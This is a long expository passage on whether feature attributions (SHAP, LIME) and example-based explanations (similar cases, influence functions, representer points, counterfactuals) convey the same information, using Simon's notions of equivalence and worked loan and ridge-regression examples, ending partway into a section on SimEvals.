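# Equivalence of feature-based and example-based explanations of model decisions

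## Feature-based and example-based explanations, and what equivalence means

A machine-learning model that refuses a loan or labels a photograph usually produces its output without an explanation. The field of explainable AI tries to supply one, and two forms are common. A feature-based explanation scores how much each part of the input contributes to the model's output; researchers also call these scores feature attributions. An example-based explanation shows other cases: similar training cases, prototypes that typify a class, training cases that strongly influenced the model, or cases for which the model gives a different output. An explanation's style is the form it takes, as distinct from the method that generates it.

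Designers of decision aids have to pick one explanation style or combine several, and they look to user experiments for guidance. Those experiments are hard to interpret without knowing whether the two styles gave users the same information.

### One refusal explained three ways

Imagine a bank whose model scores each applicant on three features, with money in thousands:

$$f(x) = 20 + \text{income} - 2 \times \text{debt} + 3 \times \text{years in current job}$$

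The bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. The average applicant earns 40, owes 8 and has held the same job for 5 years, and so scores 59. One applicant earns 34, owes 14 and has held the same job for 4 years. This applicant scores 38, so the bank refuses the loan. The bank could explain the refusal in several ways.

| What the bank shows | Income | Debt | Years in job | Model's score | Outcome |
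|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own file | 34 | 14 | 4 | 38 | refused |
| Feature scores | −6 | −12 | −3 | 59 − 21 = 38 | |
| Past applicant A | 33 | 13 | 4 | 39 | borrowed, defaulted |
| Past applicant B | 35 | 15 | 5 | 40 | borrowed, defaulted |
| Counterfactual applicant | 34 | 8 | 4 | 50 | would get the loan |

The feature scores split up the 21 points by which the applicant falls short of the average, and debt accounts for the largest share. Past applicants A and B are similar cases from the training data. Both borrowed before the bank adopted the model, and neither repaid.

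The last row is a counterfactual example, a case close to the input for which the model gives a different output. This imaginary person owes 8 instead of 14, and the bank would lend. Either an income of 46 or 8 years in the job would also reach the threshold, so there are other counterfactuals. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) calls this the Rashomon effect, since each counterfactual explains the same prediction differently.

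An explanation can also combine features and examples. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) describes marking the parts of an image that explain a prediction and linking them to relevant training cases.

### Where the scores and the cases come from

The feature scores in the table are SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, the output one would expect without knowing any feature, and reveal the features one at a time. Each feature gets the change in expected output that its arrival causes, averaged over every order in which the features could arrive. The scores then add up to the output:

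$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the base value and $\phi_i$ the score of feature $i$. For a linear model with independent features the order makes no difference, and each score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Debt therefore gets −2 × (14 − 8) = −12. (The paper's formula for linear models prints the intercept as the base value, which makes the sum come out right when the features average zero but not in a case like this one. The table uses the average output, 59, as the paper's general definition requires.)

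*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which scores the features of an input. LIME switches off random parts of the input (words in a text, patches in an image), records the model's output for each variant, and fits a small linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, and at most K features receive one. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's explanations have the same additive form as SHAP's. With its usual settings, however, LIME gives different scores from SHAP, and its scores may not add up to the model's output.

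Nearest-neighbour retrieval returns the k training cases closest to the input, and the main difficulty is choosing how to measure distance. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that a distance between raw inputs reflects the data and shows little about how the model works. Some researchers therefore compare cases by their activations in the network's last hidden layer, and others weight the features by their importance to the model. The method in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) compares the features' contributions to the predicted class, so it finds neighbours that share the prediction and the features that mattered for it. Other definitions are looser, such as the one in *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, where a similar example shares features with the input but need not share its prediction.

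Influence-based retrieval ranks training cases by their effect on the trained model. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) use derivatives of the loss to estimate, without retraining, how removing a training case would change the model's error on an input. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), removing a case with positive influence would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and removing one with negative influence would raise it.

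Influential cases do not always behave like similar cases. In a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found training images of a 7 that made the model less likely to label a test image of a 7 correctly. Cases that the model fits poorly also gain influence. For the refused applicant, the most influential past borrower might be a well-paid one whose default the model fits poorly. Showing the applicant this borrower and showing them A and B would both be example-based explanations, but the first would identify data that produced the decision, and the second would identify similar past applicants.

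### Simon's two kinds of equivalence

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, met a similar problem in psychology. Researchers in the 1970s disagreed over whether the mind stores a scene as something like sentences or something like an image, and it was unclear how the two would differ. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), Simon proposed asking when two representations are equivalent instead of describing them directly, and he gave two answers.

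Two representations are informationally equivalent if one can construct each from the other without loss. They are computationally equivalent if one can draw the same inferences from each with about the same amount of computation. Simon also allowed a looser version of computational equivalence, in which the effort may differ by a constant factor. Under this version, a slow computer and a fast one that run the same program on the same data count as equivalent.

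His example of a failure of informational equivalence is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire cube whose front and back faces seem to swap as one looks at it. Suppose a system receives the flat drawing and stores a three-dimensional reading of it, with one face labelled front and the opposite face labelled back. One can redraw the flat figure from the stored cube, but cannot tell from the figure which cube the system stored, because the lines fit both readings.

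Two representations can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent. Simon described a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with one line that cuts it into two squares and another that is a diagonal of the rectangle, and asked whether the lines meet inside it. Someone given the description in sentences, along with the axioms of geometry, could prove a theorem. Someone given coordinates for the six points could solve a pair of equations, and someone given a drawing could look. All three forms contain the same information, but Simon thought that, at least for humans, the drawing takes the least work and the sentences take the most.

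Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, made informational equivalence a precondition of computational equivalence and explained why representations with the same information can take different amounts of effort to use. They encoded a mechanics problem with three pulleys and two weights twice, once as a list of sentences and once with every fact filed under its location in the drawing. A solver makes the same seven inferences with either version, but has to examine 138 elements when using the list because the facts needed for a single step are scattered through it. When the facts are filed by location, each fact the solver needs is next to the previous one, so little searching is required.

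Their geometry problem shows a different way that a diagram saves work. The text describes two parallel lines and two lines that cross them, but it doesn't list the sides and angles of the triangles that must be proved congruent. The program had to add 78 elements in 41 steps to make such things explicit, and then only 10 more, in five steps, for the proof. Larkin and Simon assumed, without testing people in either example, that someone looking at a drawing gets those 78 elements with almost no effort. They added that a diagram is useful only to a reader who knows how to use it, and that physics students who lack the relevant rules will find diagrams largely useless.

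Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, bases an objection on that last point. On his reading, Simon's account amounts to characterising a representation by the operations that are fast on it, and which operations are fast depends on who is using it and how. He imagines a university that shelves its student files by number and then changes to alphabetical order, which keeps the information the same. Finding a file by name is quick in the alphabetical system but requires searching through all the files in the numerical one, while adding a new file is easier in the numerical system, so which system is faster depends on how it is used.

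The same goes for diagrams. The 1987 model files facts by location, which captures one use of the pulley drawing, finding what is attached to what, but a table could serve that use too. People can also use the drawing to spot symmetries or find the lowest weight, which the model leaves out. Waszek concludes that one geometrical diagram amounts to two different representations, in Simon's sense, when a novice and an expert use it.

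The objection has little effect on informational equivalence. It seems correct as an objection to computational equivalence, and accepting it requires only a modest change. Anyone who claims that feature scores are easier to use than examples has to specify the task and what practice the readers have had.

### Equivalence for a question and a reader

Whether the explanations of the refused loan pass Simon's test of informational equivalence depends on what the reader already knows. A reader who knows that the model is linear and knows the three averages can recover the whole model from the feature scores. Income's weight is −6 / (34 − 40) = 1, debt's is −12 / (14 − 8) = −2, the weight of a year in the job is −3 / (4 − 5) = 3, and the base value of 59 fixes the constant at 20. This reader can then compute the counterfactual applicant. Without the averages, the same scores fit infinitely many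 linear models. If the reader also does not know that the model is linear, the scores do not determine its output for any other applicant.

A reader who knows the model is linear might instead see the two past applicants, along with the model's scores for them and for the refused applicant. A has one thousand less income and one thousand less debt than the refused applicant, and scores one point more. B has one thousand more of each and an extra year in the job, and scores two points more. So a year in the job adds 3 points, and a thousand of income plus a thousand of debt lowers the score by 1 point. The reader can't work out the separate weights of income and debt, because the two change by equal amounts in both cases. Weights of 1 for income and −2 for debt fit the evidence, and so do 5 and −6.

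Poché and colleagues describe the same problem with images. If the retrieved objects are all red and round, a viewer may think the model relies on colour when it relies on shape. In the loan example, the counterfactual applicant would resolve the ambiguity because only their debt differs. A reader who has all three cases and the averages can reconstruct the feature scores exactly.

From the scores, this reader can work out what the model would give any applicant, but not which applicants were in the bank's records or that A and B defaulted. By Simon's strict definition the two explanations are therefore not equivalent, even for a three-feature linear model and a reader who does the algebra. Informational equivalence in his sense is too much to expect of most pairs of explanations. It is more useful to claim only that two explanations are equivalent *for a given question and a given background*,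 meaning that an ideal reader with that background would reach the same answer from either. Full informational equivalence implies this for every question. Sometimes one explanation yields everything the other does but not the reverse, as with the Necker cube. Decision theorists study this one-way relation as garbling and Blackwell's ordering.

At least four questions matter to users, and the loan explanations rank differently on each.

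*What did the model predict?* The feature scores, base value and threshold together show that the model predicted refusal. The counterfactual also shows this to a reader who knows that a counterfactual has a different outcome from the original case, because only two outcomes are possible. Cases A and B show it only to a reader who knows that the retrieval method returns cases with the same prediction.

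The explanation of a prediction depends on what the applicant is compared with. SHAP compares the applicant with the average and attributes 6 points to income. The counterfactual compares the applicant with a nearby person who would get the loan, and it does not involve income. Both explanations are true of the model, but a reader who has only one of them and does not know the model's form cannot derive the other.

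A counterfactual shows whether one particular change to the input would change the prediction, but the reader has to guess the effect of other changes. Feature scores can show whether a change would alter the prediction only under further assumptions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* gives an example in which raising a customer's credit score from 748 to 749 turns a predicted default into a predicted repayment. The customer could not learn from a large negative feature score for credit score that one more point was enough.

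Past applicants can help a reader judge whether a prediction is right, because their recorded outcomes are evidence from outside the model. If two similar borrowers both defaulted, that gives some reason to think the refusal was sound. Feature scores describe only the model, so they help with this judgment only when the reader knows something about the subject, though they can then help a great deal. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. The words behind one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A reader who recognizes these as parts of a message header can see that the classifier's reasons were bad, but a reader who doesn't could not tell this from the scores.

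### What the method computes and what the user sees

A method nearly always produces more output than the user sees. SHAP assigns a number to every feature, and a designer may show the top five as bars or blur thousands of them into a heatmap. LIME makes the cut within the method itself, by limiting the explanation to K features. Nearest-neighbour retrieval can rank the whole training set by distance, but the user sees two or three cases, often without their distances. Such a display doesn't show whether the nearest cases are far from the input, which Poché and colleagues warn can happen where training data are sparse.

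So a proof that two methods' full outputs are interchangeable does not show that two displays are. In the loan case, the model's scores for every past applicant would determine the weights if the applicants varied enough, but A and B alone do not. Showing only the largest feature score, debt, loses a different part of the model. Labels matter too, since readers can do the algebra above only if A and B are shown with the model's scores rather than just as "defaulted". Any comparison of styles is therefore a comparison of particular displays, each shaped by its method, cut-off and labels.

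Suppose an experimenter shows one group of users the three feature scores and another group applicants A and B, then asks both groups to predict the model's decisions on new applicants, a task researchers call forward simulation. The group with the feature scores does better. One possible cause is style, since people may take in a few signed numbers more easily than a pair of files. Another cause is that A and B do not separate income from debt, so the second group would do worse on some new applicants even with unlimited time and perfect arithmetic. The experimenter cannot tell from the users' answers alone how much of the gap comes from each cause.

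A tie is no easier to interpret, since users with the richer display may have ignored the extra information or found it so hard to use that it gave them no advantage. An experimenter can attribute a difference in behaviour to style only by holding the content equal, as Casolin and colleagues attempted with explanations for identifying birds, or by measuring how much each display contains and comparing that with what people did with it. If a gap remains once the content is equal, the displays are computationally unequal in Simon's sense, for those users on that task.

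## Deriving one kind of explanation from the other

Simon's strict test requires constructing each explanation from the other. Nobody can do this by hand for a large network, but for a small linear model it takes a few lines of arithmetic, which show when the construction works and where it fails.

### Splitting one prediction by case and by feature

Ridge regression fits a linear model and penalises large weights. With a penalty of 1 and no intercept, it chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

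$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the input of training case $i$ and $y_i$ is its target, the value the model should give for that input. Suppose there are three training cases with two features each: (1,0) with target 1, (0,1) with target 0, and (1,1) with target 2. The minimum lies at a weight of 7/8 for feature 1 and 3/8 for feature 2. For a new input (2,1) the model therefore predicts 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 3/8 = 17/8.

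That sum already contains a feature-based explanation, since feature 1 contributes 14/8 and feature 2 contributes 3/8. An example-based explanation takes one more step. At the minimum the derivative of the expression above is zero, and rearranging that condition gives

$$w = \sum_i a_i x_i, \qquad a_i = y_i - w \cdot x_i$$

The feature weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, where each input's weight is its target minus the trained model's output. For (1,0), the target is 1 and the output is 7/8, so its weight is 1/8. For (0,1), the target is 0 and the output is 3/8, so its weight is −3/8. For (1,1), the target is 2 and the output is 10/8, so its weight is 6/8.

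With this expression for $w$, the prediction becomes a sum over cases and features:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \sum_j a_i \, x_{ij} \, x_j$$

Each term belongs to one training case and one feature, so the terms fit in a table. The cell for (1,1) and feature 1, for instance, is 6/8 × 1 × 2 = 12/8.

| Training case | Target | Case weight | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Case's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
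| (1,0) | 1 | 1/8 | 2/8 | 0 | 2/8 |
| (0,1) | 0 | −3/8 | 0 | −3/8 | −3/8 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 6/8 | 12/8 | 6/8 | 18/8 |
| Feature's contribution | | | 14/8 | 3/8 | 17/8 |

The column totals are the feature-based explanation and the row totals are an example-based one. Both add up to the prediction because both are sums of the same six cells. Feature 2 contributes little because (1,1) and (0,1) push it in opposite directions, which the cells show but neither set of totals does.

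SHAP would give somewhat different feature scores because it compares the input with the average case instead of with zero. Both features average 2/3 here, so their scores are 7/8 × (2 − 2/3) = 7/6 for feature 1 and 3/8 × (1 − 2/3) = 1/8 for feature 2, on top of a base value of 5/6. Replacing each value of the new input with its distance from the average produces a table whose columns add up to these scores, so the argument doesn't depend on the baseline.

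### The construction works in one direction

Neither set of totals alone determines the other, since many tables have the same row totals but different column totals. The example-based explanation has an advantage because it shows the cases as well as their contributions. Suppose a reader sees all three cases, knows that they contributed 2/8, −3/8 and 18/8, and knows how ridge regression works. The inputs (1,1) and (2,1) have a dot product of 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, so the weight of (1,1) must be 18/8 divided by 3, or 6/8. The same step gives the other two weights. The weighted cases add up to (7/8, 3/8), which the reader can use to compute the feature scores of any input.

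The reverse fails. Consider a training set with only two cases, (1,0) with target 1.75 and (0,1) with target 0.75. Ridge regression with the same penalty again produces weights of 7/8 and 3/8. The two models give the same output for every possible input, so with a common baseline they also have the same feature-based explanation for every input. Their examples differ a good deal:

| Contribution to the prediction for (2,1) | Three-case training set | Two-case training set |
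|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 2/8 | 14/8 |
| (0,1) | −3/8 | 3/8 |
| (1,1) | 18/8 | absent |

The case (0,1) lowers the prediction in the three-case set and raises it by the same amount in the two-case set. A reader could not determine which effect it had from any number of feature scores, because training on either set produces the same weights.

A developer who has the training set can use the feature weights to compute the error on each training case, and those errors are the case weights. The two explanations are therefore fully interchangeable for the developer. As with the refused loan, this depends on what the reader already has.

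Users of a decision aid usually see only a few neighbours, without weights. The two training cases nearest to (2,1) are (1,1) with target 2 and (1,0) with target 1. A reader who sees only these might conclude that each feature is worth 1, because adding feature 2 takes the target from 1 to 2. That overstates feature 2, whose weight is 3/8, because the display leaves out one case.

The two neighbours do not determine which feature matters more. If the missing case, (0,1), had a target of 3 instead of 0, the feature weights would be 4/8 and 12/8, and the contributions for (2,1) would be 8/8 and 12/8. The display would look the same, but feature 2 would now matter more than feature 1.

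Adding contributions to the display helps only partly. The two neighbours contribute 18/8 and 2/8, which together exceed the prediction of 17/8, so a reader can infer that the remaining cases contribute −3/8 in total, but not which feature that comes from. A real training set has thousands of remaining cases, and two or three neighbours may account for a very small share of the prediction.

### Representer points in neural networks

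The ridge derivation relied on a linear model, a penalty on its weights and a derivative of zero. Statisticians have long known a general result of this kind, the representer theorem, but it covers only a particular family of functions. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High Dimensional Models* notes that neural networks need not belong to that family. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by applying the derivation only to the last layer.

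A typical classifier turns an input $x$ into a list of hidden features $h(x)$ through many layers, and then multiplies these by a matrix of weights to get one score per class. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. If one treats the hidden features as the inputs of a linear model, the score $s(x)$ splits in the same way as before:

$$s(x) = \sum_i a_i \; h(x_i) \cdot h(x), \qquad a_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s(x_i)}$$

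Here $n$ is the number of training cases, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $L_i$ the loss on case $i$. With squared error and $\lambda n = 1$, the case weight is again the remaining error. If the hidden features are also the raw inputs, the formula becomes the ridge example. Yeh and colleagues call each term of the sum a representer value. A training case has a large representer value only if its weight is large and its hidden features resemble those of the input.

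The theorem has three conditions. The last layer, which maps hidden features to scores, must be linear. Training must include a squared penalty on that layer's weights, with $\lambda$ above zero. Training must also have reached a stationary point, where the derivative of the penalised loss is zero. This point need not be the best possible solution, which nobody can guarantee finding for a deep network. But training must reach it precisely, and ordinary training often stops short, so Yeh and colleagues finish training the last layer with a more exact optimiser.

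Many existing networks don't meet these conditions, so Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty added, using the old network's outputs as targets in place of the true labels. The exact split then holds for the refitted network, which only approximates the original. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the probabilities they rebuilt from the training cases had a correlation of almost 1 with a network's output probabilities. But most of those probabilities were near 0 or 1, so the test is less informative about inputs on which the network was unsure.

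The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) raises two further reservations. The method uses only the last layer's representation, whereas influence functions account for the whole model. And because it requires a particular training set-up, it arguably belongs with models designed to be interpretable rather than with methods for explaining an arbitrary model after training.

The main limitation on equivalence is that the columns of the network's table stand for hidden features, which mean nothing to most users. Each row stands for a training case, so the row totals are a good example-based explanation. The column totals score the hidden features, and converting them into scores for pixels or words takes a further step.

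Yeh and colleagues take that step by differentiating both sides of the formula with respect to the input. The left side becomes a sensitivity map, a common feature-based explanation that shows how strongly each pixel affects the score. The right side becomes a weighted sum of maps, one for each training image, which exactly equals the sensitivity map of the test image. For a photograph of a zebra, the overall map concentrated on the face. Among the four training images that contributed most, the map for the one with the clearest face also concentrated there, while the other three maps put more weight on the background.

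These maps have the same additive structure as the ridge table, with pixels as columns, but they split the score's sensitivity rather than the score. The difference does not matter in the ridge example, because multiplying each sensitivity by the corresponding input value recovers the cells. In a deep network, these products do not generally add up to the score.

The case weights can also reveal mistakes in the training data. Yeh and colleagues examined a classifier that mislabelled 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the antelope score. Each of the four showed an antelope with a larger animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labelled as the larger animal. A heatmap over a misclassified antelope could at best show where on the animal the network went wrong, not that the network had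 learned from the training labels to ignore small antelopes.

### Which part of which training image

Yeh and colleagues' maps mark pixels in the new image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) instead marks pixels in the training images, to find which regions of them matter for a given prediction.

One method starts with a score for each pair of a training image and a test image. For each image, it computes the direction in which one more training step on that image would move the network's parameters. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the directions agree, training on one image also reduces the loss on the other. The method then computes how much the score would change with a small change to each pixel of the training image, averages the results over noisy copies of the image to smooth them, and displays them as a heatmap.

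One can read such a heatmap as an estimate of a row of the table. In the ridge example, differentiating a case's contribution with respect to one of the case's own features, with the case's weight held fixed, and then multiplying by that feature's value gives exactly the cell. Bacha and George omit the multiplication and start from a similarity score instead of a contribution. Their heatmaps therefore indicate where the large cells are but don't split the prediction into amounts that add up.

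Images also complicate the table. In ridge regression, feature 1 of a training case interacts only with feature 1 of the input, so one column serves for both. But a dog may be on the left of a training image and on the right of the test image, so a complete account would have to link regions of the two images. Bacha and George's maps show which regions of a training image are relevant to a given test image. For a training photograph that contained both a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) combines data attribution with feature attribution to show relevant features in both the test case and the training cases.

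To check the heatmaps, Bacha and George trained a small network on CIFAR-10, picked 50 test images, and paired each with the 20 held-out images that scored highest for it. They kept only the top-scoring pixels of each held-out image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, took one training step on the altered image, and measured how the loss on the test image changed. As a control, they repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

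| Share of pixels kept | Change in test loss, top pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The top pixels did better than random pixels at every level below 100 percent, although at 70 percent the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The maps seem to locate pixels that matter, but random pixels are a weak control because they destroy shapes that the top pixels may leave partly intact. The top 10 percent of pixels also reduced the loss more than the top 50 percent did, which could not happen if each pixel had a fixed, additive share.

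In their best example, Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of every training photograph of a sheep. The network relied on this shortcut and often labelled sheep as cows at test time, when the square was absent. For one such error, Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highlighted the sheep, which does not explain the error. The most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and the heatmap for that image highlighted the square.

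No heatmap of that test photograph could have marked the red square, because the photograph did not contain one. This limit affects feature scores for a single input but applies less to feature scores in general. A heatmap of another image that did have a red square might well have exposed the problem, though an auditor would have had to think of trying such an image.

Bacha and George also work through a small ridge regression, but they split the prediction differently from the method above. They multiply each case's coefficient by its target, whereas the table here uses the remaining error. In their example, both methods credit the whole prediction to the same case and the same feature. Applied to the three-case example, their formula gives contributions of 5/8, 0 and 12/8 for the cases and 15/8 and 2/8 for the features. Each set also adds up to 17/8. Adding up correctly therefore doesn't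 make a table the only correct one, so anyone who claims to have derived feature scores from examples should say which split they used.

### Shared techniques are not shared information

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe feature-based and example-based methods as parts of a single framework. They argue that methods for scoring input features, training cases and internal components of a model use the same techniques: removing things and observing how the output changes, following gradients, or fitting a linear approximation. For example, LIME fits a linear model to the outputs that result from including or excluding features, and Datamodels, a method for scoring training data, does the same with training cases.

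This is a convincing account of how researchers build the methods, and it suggests that improvements in one area may carry over to another. It does not imply that the explanations contain the same information. In the ridge example, one can apply the Shapley formula, the averaging rule behind SHAP, to either features or training cases. Revealing the two features in every order, starting from zero, gives them scores of 1.75 and 0.375. Adding the three training cases in every order, and retraining each time, gives them scores of 0.575, −0.025 and 1.575. Zhang and colleagues call this second technique Data Shapley. Both lists add up to 2.125 (17/8), but someone who has only one list cannot work out the other.

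The choice of technique matters even among scores for training cases. The table below gives four scores for how much each case contributed to the same prediction. The removal effect is the change in the prediction when one deletes the case and retrains the model.

| Training case | Row total | Target-based split | Removal effect | Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.575 |
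| (0,1) | −0.375 | 0 | −0.075 | −0.025 |
| (1,1) | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.575 |
| Sum | 2.125 | 2.125 | 1.175 | 2.125 |

All four methods rank (1,1) first. The row total for (1,1) is twice its removal effect because, when (1,1) is removed, the other two cases partly compensate for it. If a designer displayed the two cases with the largest absolute scores, the row totals would select (1,1) and (0,1), while the other three methods would select (1,1) and (1,0). The examples users see for the same prediction of the same model would therefore depend on the method.

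Zhang and colleagues claim only that the types of attribution share techniques. They write that each type provides "different and complementary information about model behavior", and they acknowledge that gradient-based methods compute gradients for different purposes. They also report a stronger unification within feature-based methods, where eight well-known ones, including LIME and SHAP, all approximate the model around an input and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss function they use. They only hypothesise that something similar might unify the methods for scoring training data.

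*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a true decomposition of a trained network's output, but not one that links features to cases. It splits the output into the output before training, a contribution for each combination of training case, parameter and training step, and a separate term for weight decay, the penalty that shrinks the parameters. The formula covers AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, but evaluating it requires a numerical approximation. With a fine enough approximation, the sum reproduced every classification decision of three small networks, but with a coarser one it matched one of them, a transformer trained on modular addition, only 75 percent of the time.

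Summing the decomposition over parameters and steps gives scores for training cases, and summing it over cases and steps gives scores for parameters. The decomposition has no axis for input features, as Eichin and colleagues say. So although it is much larger than the ridge table, it doesn't contain the column totals that a feature-based explanation needs.

They also caution that the scores are not causal. When they tested how well the case scores predicted the effect of training on different subsets of the data, the scores did about as well as TracIn, an established gradient-based method, and slightly worse than TRAK, which uses a linear approximation. None of the methods did well. An exact decomposition can still be a poor predictor of what happens when a case is removed. The ridge table, for example, is exact but is off by a factor of two for its most important case.

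### Feature importance from counterfactuals

Counterfactuals are examples too, and a reader can sometimes derive feature weights from them. The refused applicant could have got the loan with 12 thousand more income, 6 thousand less debt or 4 more years in the job. A reader who knows that the model is linear and that each change just reaches the threshold can conclude that a thousand of debt counts twice as much as a thousand of income, and a year in the job three times as much. If the reader also knows that the applicant fell 12 points short, they can calculate the exact weights. This requires one counterfactual for each feature and no training data.

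In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) use a cruder method that works for any model. It generates several counterfactuals for an input and scores each feature by the share of them in which that feature changes. They average the scores over sets of one to eight counterfactuals. One version uses DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals that differ from one another. The other, WachterCF, runs a simpler search several times from random starting points.

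For the three loan counterfactuals, this method gives income, debt and years in the job a score of 1/3 each, whereas their SHAP scores were −6, −12 and −3, respectively. The method counts how often a feature changes but ignores how far it had to change and in which direction. If the bank had generated only the counterfactual with less debt, debt would score 1 and the other features 0.

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that outputs yes when 0.45 times feature 1 plus 0.1 times feature 2 is at least 0.5. They explain its output for an input where both features equal 1.

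| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, compared with the median case | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, compared with all training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Counterfactuals from DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Counterfactuals from WachterCF | 1.0 | 0.975 |

The counterfactual scores for the two features are nearly equal because reducing either feature can flip the answer. LIME and SHAP give feature 1 a higher score because it has the larger weight. SHAP scores also vary considerably with the values used for comparison. For example, with feature 1 at 1 and feature 2 at its median of about 0.5, the total is already at the threshold, so raising feature 2 to 1 does not change the answer.

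Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues explain the disagreement through two notions of cause. A feature's value is necessary for an output to the extent that changing it alone would change the output, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed keeps the output the same, whatever happens to the other features. On their account, counterfactuals address necessity, while LIME and SHAP lean towards sufficiency.

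They turn necessity and sufficiency into tests of any feature ranking. For necessity, they try to generate counterfactuals that change only one chosen feature and record the share of attempts that succeed. For sufficiency, they hold the chosen feature fixed, let all the others vary, and record how far the success rate falls below the rate with every feature free. They ran the tests on the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, using 200 inputs from each of three datasets. The datasets on incomes and on loans from the company LendingClub each have 8 features, and the one on German credit applicants has 20.

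In the German credit data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50 percent, and it was often below 30 percent. Changing only features outside the top three almost always changed the model's decision. Sufficiency was close to zero in the income and German credit data. The strongest single feature was the loan grade in the LendingClub data. LIME ranked it first for 98 percent of inputs and SHAP for 73 percent, but its sufficiency was still below 20 percent when DiCE generated the counterfactuals.

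The tests behind these numbers are harder to pass than they seem, so the results are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they look. In the German credit data, the tests compare one feature with seventeen, and seventeen features offer many more ways to change an output. Each test also calls for up to eight distinct counterfactuals. The loan grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six, and it could not reach 100 percent however much the model relied on it. The same problem arises with the refused applicant's three features. Changing any one of them could secure the loan, so each is fully necessary in the paper's sense, and for the same reason none is sufficient. Yet SHAP's scores for the applicant are correct for what they measure. The tests do show that a user should not read a high feature score as "this is what would have to change".

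Among the top three features, those with higher scores were mostly more necessary. The exception was the feature that LIME ranked second in the income data, which was usually a person's education.

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also compared the scores directly. In the LendingClub data, all the methods agreed well because the loan grade dominated. In the income data, agreement between the counterfactual scores and those of LIME and SHAP declined as the number of counterfactuals grew. In the German credit data, DiCE's scores had a correlation below 0.25 with those of LIME and SHAP for every number of counterfactuals, and the correlation was sometimes negative. The two features that DiCE's counterfactuals changed most, for 98 percent of the inputs, ranked 13th and 18th out of 20 in LIME.

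Methods disagreed within each explanation style as well as between the two styles. In the German credit data, the scores from WachterCF agreed more closely with those from LIME and SHAP than with those from DiCE. LIME and SHAP often ranked features differently for individual inputs even where their average scores agreed.

The disagreement was greatest in a hospital dataset with 222 features, where a neural network predicted whether an emergency patient would be admitted. The correlation between LIME and SHAP was almost zero. DiCE's counterfactuals ranked the measurements taken on arrival as most important, LIME ranked the patients' complaints highest, and SHAP ranked demographic features highest. An auditor who used only LIME might judge the model fair, while one who used SHAP would have reason to examine how it treats race and gender.

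Some of this may come from how SHAP was set up. To save time, Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues ran it against the median case alone, which they say may have weakened it. In their two-feature example, that choice changed feature 2's score from 0.28 to 0.

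## Testing what explanations reveal with a trained predictor

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues compared the scores themselves, but two sets of scores can differ in every number and still let a reader answer the same question. A more direct approach is to train a second machine-learning model on exactly what users would see and measure how well it answers the questions they would face.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure called SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). They meant it to help researchers choose which explanations to test in a user study, not to replace the study.

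### How SimEvals works

The researcher first decides what question users will answer and what counts as a correct answer. In forward simulation, the correct answer is the model's output, even when the model is wrong.

Next, the researcher builds a dataset of pairs, each containing what a user would see and the correct answer. For the bank, a pair with a feature-based explanation would contain an applicant's income, debt and years in the job, the three SHAP scores, and the answer "refused". An input with $d$ features and a score for each becomes a list of $2d$ numbers.

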